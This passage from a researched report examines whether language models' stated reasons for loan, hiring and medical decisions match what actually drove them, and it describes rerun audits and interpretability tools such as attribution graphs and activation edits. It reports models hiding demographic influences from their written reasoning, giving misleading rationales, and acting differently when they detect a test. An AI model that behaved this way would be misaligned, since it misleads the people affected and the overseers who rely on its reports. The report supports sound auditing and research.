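The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. A second method of judging the same 10,276 cases raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Young found a rate for DeepSeek-R1 almost twice the one Anthropic found, which he attributes to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure. The higher figures therefore don't prove that models became more open between 2025 and 2026.

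Some researchers question this test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a planted hint. For example, the hint might lead a model to examine one option more closely and find an argument that does determine its answer. An applicant would still want to know about the hint. Another objection is that better models will stop being influenced by hints, leaving researchers with nothing to measure. In Young's experiments, though, hints still changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model.

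### Changing one fact in the file

A lender is more interested in the facts that applications normally contain. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, was better qualified as a nurse. In 100 runs, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never gender.

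To turn such comparisons into a score, Matton and colleagues first measure how much each fact matters:

effect of a fact = average over its other possible values of D(answers with the fact changed ‖ answers to the original)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the model gives each answer equally often in both versions and grows as the frequencies move apart. For gender in the nursing example it is

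0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42

They then count how often the explanations give that fact as a reason, which for gender is 0% of the time. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the facts' effects and how often the explanations cite them, across all the facts in a question. A score of 1 means the explanations cite facts in proportion to their effects, and a negative score means they tend to cite facts with smaller effects more often.

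They tested three models on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical exams, with 50 responses to each version of a question.

| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The scores are imprecise because there were so few questions, and the last score could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.01 and 0.59. The individual cases are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental state had a larger effect on Claude's answer (0.32) than any other fact, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

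A model can also score well and still have a serious fault. GPT-3.5 scored highest on the social questions, but its explanations concealed social bias more often than GPT-4o's did. GPT-4o more often refused to choose between two people because the question mentioned their social identity, and then gave the question's ambiguity as its reason.

These models are now several generations old. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven newer ones, mostly from 2025, on hiring, university admission and loan decisions. The loan test used 2,500 artificial applications. One language model proposed factors that might matter, and software then wrote two versions of each application that differed in one factor. They called a factor unmentioned if the model gave it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where changing the factor reversed the decision. The table lists some of the unmentioned factors.

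| Difference between the two loan applications | Model | Rise in approval rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 |
| Signs of good English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 |
| Minority religion instead of majority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |
| Woman instead of man | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.8 |

All the unmentioned gender effects in the three tasks favoured women, and all the unmentioned race or ethnicity effects favoured minorities. Other researchers examined models' internal computation and found similar effects in hiring. An effect of a few points is small for one person but adds up over thousands of applications.

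To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain applicants and not to mention this in its reasoning. They detected 85% of these hidden preferences. The method can only find factors that someone has thought of testing. It also measures an average, so a 3.7-point difference across 2,500 applications does not show that religion decided any particular application.

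A model can also mention a factor but misstate its role in the decision. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about applicants' likely race far more often than the other models. In loan cases, it called demographic details "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Under the test, this counts as a mention even if the detail did affect the decision.

### Predicting the answer to an altered case

An accurate explanation should help people predict what the model would do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question about a person's record, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a second person who differed in one or two features, once without the explanation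 and once with it. The score is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for instance, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs a similar test with both human and language-model judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

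So these explanations do carry information, but much of it may not come from any knowledge the model has of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the substitutes worked nearly as well: for the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. They take the drop, which appeared in all five model families, as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

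Some explanations were also much worse than the average. Between about 6% and 9% of those by leading models misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it swerved, contrary to that principle. At a failure rate of 7%, a lender that sent out 10,000 explanations would seriously mislead 700 people.

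Models are also unreliable at predicting their own behaviour. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that when someone asks a model which small change would have reversed its decision, the model proposes either a much larger change than necessary or one that may not work. Prompting it to predict its own answer first does not help significantly. If a model writes that an applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, the lender still has to rerun the model with that income to check.

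### Tasks that cannot be done without the written steps

Emmons and colleagues replied to this kind of evidence in 2025 by distinguishing a chain of thought that justifies an answer from one that computes it. They argue that if a model cannot do a task without writing down intermediate results, the writing has to contain much of the real reasoning, and an observer can learn from it. Bowen Baker and colleagues similarly argue that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it does not exactly match the internal computation.

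One way to test whether a model needs its written steps is to remove them and see if the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) does this for 16 models. For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, single steps were necessary 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, the figure was below 18%. This supports the idea that some chains of thought affect the model's answer, though the evidence rests on one paper's measure. The measure can also miss reasoning the model uses, because removing a step changes nothing if another step repeats it.

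The reply only partly reassures a lender, because a language model can probably judge a one-page loan application without writing anything down, so its real reasons need not appear in the text. As Arcuschin and colleagues point out, even a chain of thought that the model needs may omit some of the information behind the answer. Suppose a lender asks a language model to apply the scoring rule from the first section. The model writes out the sum and uses it to reach the total, but first it has to judge whether a balance of €900 counts as low. The applicant's name could influence that judgement without appearing in the written reasoning, even if the sum is correct.

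Young cites work by Meek and colleagues on monitorability, which is roughly how well an observer can keep track of a model by reading its reasoning. They found that monitorability varies sharply between model families, and that a model can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor because its reasoning leaves out key factors.

### Training models to report what influenced them

Developers could add a reward for accurate explanations if ordinary training does not provide one. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In one example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and inserting the word "secretly" might change its answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". The training rewards the model for mentioning the inserted word in its explanation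 if the word changed the answer, and for leaving the word out if it did not.

The score is the correlation between the inserted text's influence and whether the model mentions it. A model that always mentions the text, or never does, scores 0. After training, Llama scored 0.54 and Qwen 0.40 on new examples with inserted words. On new examples with planted opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", they scored 0.66 and 0.61. The untrained models scored close to zero.

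Simpler training worked less well. When Cheah and colleagues only taught the models to answer yes or no to whether a word had changed their decision, the models became fairly good at it. But in their explanations they often still wrote that the word had made no difference. (The paper gives identical scores for the two kinds of training on planted opinions, so one pair may be a copying error.)

The training hardly carried over from one kind of influence to another. Llama scored 0.18 on planted opinions after training on inserted words, and no other combination showed a similar effect. This is a serious weakness for a lender, because nobody can train a model in advance on every fact that might sway it. The researchers also labelled the influential words before training began. Since training changes a model's decisions, some of the improvement may come from those decisions shifting to match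 the earlier labels.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used more varied training material. Their software searches models' ordinary responses for odd behaviour, edits the prompt, and runs each version 30 times. For example, the model Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one of 30 after the software renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

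They then trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change the models' own behaviour. The models improved substantially, including on prompts from a new source and on planted cues they had not trained on. Training them to write full explanations gave weaker and mixed results. An applicant needs a full explanation, so yes/no predictions are of little direct use to her. Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone who has the model can run the edited prompt instead of asking for a prediction.

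### What a lender can tell the applicant

A lender should test a language model's stated reason before copying it into a refusal notice. American law requires lenders to give the actual principal reasons for a refusal, and the EU's Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The model's stated reason might meet both requirements, but the lender can't know that without testing it.

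It can, however, run the model again on altered files. This works whatever the model writes about itself, because it relies only on what goes in and what decision comes out. Suppose the lender replaces its scoring rule with a language model, which refuses an applicant with a short account history, a high card balance and a missed payment. The model's text blames the missed payment. The lender runs four versions of her file 50 times each, with these invented results:

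| Version of the file | Approved in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 3 |
| Same facts in different words | 4 |
| No missed payment | 5 |
| Long history and low balance | 46 |

The stated reason fails the test because removing the missed payment barely changes the result. The lender can truthfully tell the applicant that the model would very probably have approved her if she had had a long history and a low balance.

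The second row is a control. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and small changes of wording can alter a response for no apparent reason. So a fact counts as a reason only if changing it affects the answer clearly more than rewording does. Setting the software to always give the same answer to the same prompt removes the variation between runs but not the sensitivity to wording, so the lender should still test several phrasings.

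The number of runs limits what the lender can detect. If the model approves a file about half the time, 50 runs measure the approval rate to within about 14 percentage points. That is enough to detect the effect of history and balance in the table. The lender would need roughly 2,900 runs of each version to reliably detect an effect of 3.7 points, like that of religion on Claude Sonnet 4. For effects this small, an auditor would do better to compare many applicants, as Arcuschin and colleagues did.

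If the model approves the applicant's original file in 24 of 50 runs, she was refused partly by chance, and no list of reasons from her file would explain that honestly. The lender should tell her that the model gave inconsistent results and have a person decide.

A notice could therefore state:

- that a language model made or recommended the decision, and what part a person played;
- what information the model received, including any letters or notes;
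- which changes the lender tested, and how often each led to approval;
- how consistent the model was on the original file.

To support these statements later, the lender has to keep the exact prompt, the settings and the model version. A lender that uses a model over the internet may lose access to that version when the provider updates the model.

Reruns are limited too, because they show only the effects of changes that somebody tries. Mayne and colleagues also occasionally saw signs that a model had recognised it was being tested, so altered files should look like ordinary applications.

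A lender can reduce the problem by using the language model only to extract facts, such as the age of an account, from the applicant's documents. The lender could then make the decision with a published points table. The applicant could check each extracted fact against her own papers, and the reasons for a refusal would follow from the table.

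## Explaining a decision from a neural network's internal computation

The most demanding kind of explanation traces the steps inside the network that led from an applicant's file to the decision. Rerunning a lender's model on altered files does not reveal these steps. Tracing them might uncover an influence that nobody had thought to test, such as a guess at the applicant's ethnicity from the name of her college. Researchers can now give part of such an explanation for some outputs of large language models.

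### Turning activity into readable parts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers. In most layers, attention copies information from one token's list to another's, and then an MLP, a block of simple units called neurons, computes new values for each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token that could come next.

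Anyone who has the weights can record all of these numbers, but nobody can read the record as a set of reasons, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them.

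A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It rewrites the activations x at one layer as a sum of patterns from a very large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern of activations, and each a measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training rewards a close match and penalises using many patterns at once, so almost every a is zero for any one token. Researchers label a pattern by reading the passages in which it is strongest, and many patterns match something a person can name. Researchers usually call these patterns "features", but "component" avoids confusion with the features in an applicant's file.

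Sparse autoencoders describe the state of the model at one layer without showing how it leads to the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that this step is hard to trace because each component typically combines a great many neurons, each of which responds in its own nonlinear way. They therefore explored transcoders, which learn to produce the same output as an MLP from the same input, but have many more units and use only a few at a time. An analyst can then follow those few units instead of the neurons.

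Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to whole models. In their version, a component reads the activations at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

MLP output at layer n ≈ W₁ₙa₁ + W₂ₙa₂ + … + Wₙₙaₙ

Here aₖ lists the strengths of the components that read at layer k, and Wₖₙ holds the learned weights from those components to layer n. The dictionary trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million components. On average, about 235 of them are active for each token.

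### From components to a graph

An attribution graph maps how these components influence one another, and finally the output, for a single prompt. To build one, researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder and keep the attention patterns that the original model used on that prompt. They add the remaining differences back in as "error nodes", so that the traced version gives exactly the original output. The influence of component s on component t is then

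A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the strength of s and w(s → t) is the weight of the connection between them. The influences arriving at a component add up, and it becomes active only if the total passes a threshold.

Suppose a network computes the scoring rule with one internal component for the 90-point bonus. A long history and a low balance each send this component 1, and its threshold is 1.5. For a customer who has both, and a missed payment, these inputs total 2, so the component activates with strength 2. Its connection to the score has a weight of 45, so it adds 2 × 45 = 90 points. The graph would show that history and balance combine in one component before they reach the score, which the Shapley values of 55 and 55 in an earlier section did not show.

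Real graphs are much larger and can have millions of connections even for short prompts, so software removes the weaker connections and researchers group components with similar meanings by hand. The simplified graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress a group of components in the original and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts. In the small network, suppressing the bonus component should lower the customer's score from 610 to 520.

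A stricter test replaces one intermediate step with another. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. The graph showed one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas components and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

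### A traced medical question

One example in Lindsey and colleagues' paper resembles a consequential decision. They described to the model a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The model had to choose one further symptom to ask about. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

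The graph had four main parts:

1. Components for the pregnancy and for each of the symptoms became active.
2. Together they activated components for preeclampsia, a word that did not occur in the prompt. The pregnancy contributed most, followed by the blood pressure, and the other findings contributed less.
3. Components for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts became active at the same time, as a rival diagnosis.
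4. The preeclampsia components activated others for its remaining symptoms, including the two that the model was most likely to name.

The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia components. The components for its symptoms switched off, and the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. This is good evidence that the model used the diagnosis to reach its original answer.

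The model also wrote a rationale for its question, naming preeclampsia. A doctor who read only that text would have got the main reason right. The graph adds the relative weight of each finding and some evidence that the stated reason was the real one.

Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook case, and their analysis of a harder one was less clear. In the harder case, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, which suggest heart failure, and the model's suggested follow-up question was about chest pain. Components representing a blocked coronary artery supported that answer, but they received only weak input from his symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses, or whether the danger of a heart attack had influenced its choice.

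### How much the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even in those the graphs cover only a small fraction of what the model does. The estimate is weak evidence of how well the method would work on loan files, which are longer and less tidy than most of their prompts.

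Part of the remainder is activity that the dictionary fails to reproduce. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Error nodes represent this missing activity, but nobody can interpret them. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a malware request written in scrambled letters, they could not find out what had triggered the model's refusal, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

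The substitute may also reach the same output through different steps. Without the error correction, the largest substitute for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure does not carry over to other models or to easy text. A cross-layer transcoder can also merge several steps into one. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a simpler transcoder showed a path of seven components, all related to Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version merged into its first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the original model may have used the longer path.

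Interventions give some protection against such errors. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one component's influence on another in the graph and the effect of switching the first one off in the original model. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably good a few layers later but much worse many layers later. The tests on particular examples were also lenient, because the researchers usually altered several components at once, tried different layers and kept the layer with the largest effect.

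Another gap that matters especially for a refused applicant is that the graphs don't explain why the model attends to some parts of the text over others. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, its graph showed that it chose B because B was marked as the correct answer, but not how the model had identified B as correct. A model that reads a loan file has to find the relevant figures among many others, and it probably relies heavily on attention to do so.

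Second, the graphs show only active components. In the small scoring network, the lender refused the applicant with 500 points because the bonus component was inactive, so her graph would leave out the component that explains the refusal. A researcher who suspected this could add the component by hand or compare the applicant's graph with an approved customer's. But the researcher would need that hypothesis first, and the method is attractive mainly because it doesn't require one.

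The work is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues write that when the method works, a trained reader usually understands a graph overall within one or two hours, before any follow-up tests. Anthropic estimates that analyzing a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours, and expects texts of thousands of words to require better methods and perhaps help from AI.

### Since the first graphs

In May 2025 Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, software that builds attribution graphs for models with public weights and lets users set components to chosen values and watch the output change (Anthropic, 2025). Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. Goodfire separately replicated the tracing of a simple mechanism. An outside auditor can therefore try the method without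 the developer's help if someone has trained transcoders for the model. But the auditor cannot infer from success on a simple mechanism how often the method would work on credit applications.

Researchers have also found faults in the components themselves, whether they come from transcoders or sparse autoencoders. One is splitting, where a large dictionary divides a concept into pieces that are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no component that was active for all twelve. Another is absorption, where a specific component takes over part of a general one, so the general one represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". In a lending model, a component labelled "low income" might be active for one poor applicant and inactive for another, and an analyst who compared their graphs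 could mistake this for a difference in treatment.

Labels can be wrong too. Researchers studying addition could check a component against every pair of two-digit numbers, and they found that they had mislabelled several by relying on text examples alone. They had labelled one component as representing any sum ending in 5, but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Nobody can check a label such as "unreliable borrower" so thoroughly. Language models can do some of this work, and Ameisen and colleagues already used them to score how interpretable the components were. Those scores rose with the size of the dictionary, but they measure only whether a label fits a component, which is one part of explaining a decision.

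A method from July 2026 gives quicker readings. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for internal patterns that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer n they calculate

Jₙ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(n, t)

The matrix Jₙ measures how a small change in the activations h at layer n and token t affects the final activations at the same token or a later one, averaged over tokens and a thousand prompts. Multiplying a particular activation by Jₙ and then applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce.

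The words need not appear in the prompt or the answer. The list included "halfway" and "done" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed such patterns, the model could still write fluently and draw many inferences automatically, but it did worse at more complex internal reasoning. They interpret the patterns as a small shared workspace, comparable in some functions to the part of human thought that people can report. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

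For a single decision, such a list can suggest what an auditor should test. If "immigrant" ranked high while a model read an application that never used the word, the auditor could test whether that concept affected the outcome. The list alone would not show that it did, because it reflects what an activation does on average across many contexts. A list with no suspect words would prove even less. The method finds only concepts that fit in a single token, its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and much of the automatic processing lies outside the workspace, where a bias could operate without ever appearing as a word.

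### A hidden preference in hiring

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) is the most relevant study for people affected by algorithmic decisions. It combines tests of a model's outputs with an edit to its internal computation. Karvonen and Marks gave language models 111 real résumés from information technology and asked whether to interview each candidate. They submitted each résumé several times, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, and the results are averages over the four.

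In a simple version of the task, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero. The gaps grew when the prompt included details that a real employer might add, such as the company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when limited to a yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

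The largest gaps reached 12 points. Every gap favoured Black over White candidates or women over men, the same direction that Arcuschin and colleagues found for factors the models didn't mention. The gaps stayed about the same size after Karvonen and Marks deleted the wording about diversity on Meta's page, which had seemed a likely cause.

Removing names would not have solved the problem. In another test, the résumés were anonymous but listed membership of a college alumni group. Models favoured alumni of two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, over alumni of Georgetown and Emory.

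Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They also found none when they examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4, running as a reasoning model, changed its decision when the candidate's identity changed. In one pair, the model recommended interviewing Tamika Williams and wrote that her skills from government work were transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military.

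To remove the preference, the researchers edited the activations of four open models. They used separate, artificial texts to find the direction in which average activations differ between Black and White candidates, and another for men and women. For each direction u they calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups, and then replaced every activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the position of v along the direction. If the group averages lie at 1 and 3, the midpoint is 2, and an activation at 2.8 moves to 2 while everything at right angles to u stays the same. The edit applies to every token and layer.

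The method reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1. It also worked on the college résumés, although the directions came from other texts. This supports the researchers' view that the models were inferring race from the college. The table shows the side effects on a general knowledge test and on the share of candidates invited in the realistic setting.

| Model | Change in test score, in percentage points | Invited before the edit | Invited after the edit |
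|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in invitations mainly to correcting bias. That is hard to accept for Gemma-3 12B, whose invitation rate rose by 13.5 points. If two groups are equally large and their rates differ by 12 points, raising the lower rate to match the higher adds only 6 points to the average. Closing a gender gap of the same size would add at most another 6. The edit probably changed some decisions for other reasons.

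An earlier attempt was less successful. According to Karvonen and Marks, Nguyen and Tan (2025) erased information about race from two smaller models used for high-stakes decisions. This roughly halved the bias, but the method generalized poorly to prompts with a different format. Karvonen and Marks also used sparse autoencoders to find which components most affected the choice between yes and no in their own hiring task. Models in which components for race or gender ranked high seemed to develop larger gaps in realistic tests. But the researchers tested few models, and they warn that they had enough freedom in the analysis to find a pattern by chance.

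### Inside the model or outside it

Looking inside a large model can reveal what its own explanations and outside tests miss. A model's account of its computation is unreliable, even for trivial tasks. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, but the graph showed one path that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Outside tests can also mislead, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the workspace during some safety evaluations, and suppressing those patterns could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before.

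Methods that examine only inputs and outputs can also be faithful. "The model would have approved you with a lower balance" is a claim about inputs and outputs, so rerunning the model with a lower balance can confirm it completely. Lindsey and colleagues treat an intervention's effect on the output as the most important check on a graph, and they consider simpler methods complementary to their own. Karvonen and Marks discovered the bias with paired résumés, though they needed the internal edit to reduce it.

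The outside test is also more useful to most people affected by a decision. An applicant can act on a statement about her balance, but not on a diagram with hundreds of components. Such a diagram would also be unlikely to be concise and intelligible enough for the EU's Court of Justice.

The case for examining a model's internals is strongest when the input that matters is hard to isolate. If a model infers ethnicity from a combination of college, district and phrasing, a tester who changes only the inputs has to find and replace every clue. An internal edit can neutralise the inference in one step. A lender could rerun a refused applicant's file with this edit and see whether the decision changes. The test would need a control, such as the same edit along several unrelated directions, because side effects like those in Gemma-3 12B could also reverse a refusal.

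### What a lender could deliver for one refusal

Today, a lender can obtain at best a partial account of the steps behind one of a large model's outputs, supported by a few interventions. Even this requires the model's weights and a transcoder trained for that model, so a lender that uses a commercial model over the internet would depend on the provider.

The labour alone rules this out as a routine service. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people a year and the success rate of one in four holds for its files. Explaining about 2,500 refusals at one or two hours each would take 2,500 to 5,000 hours, not counting failed attempts or follow-up tests, and the other 7,500 people would get no explanation. Real applications are longer than the prompts in the research, so the success rate would probably be lower and each explanation would probably take longer.

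A graph also has no known error rate. An intervention can show that a component affected this output, but a graph with no sign of race does not prove that the lender's model ignored race. Lindsey and colleagues warn of a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss important computation in a safety audit, and an audit for discrimination carries the same risk.

A lender could reasonably reserve internal analysis for high-stakes disputes and audit samples, and treat its findings as hypotheses to test. If a graph or a word list suggests that an applicant's college affected the decision, the lender can change the college in her file and run the model again. It can then report the result in one sentence of her notice.
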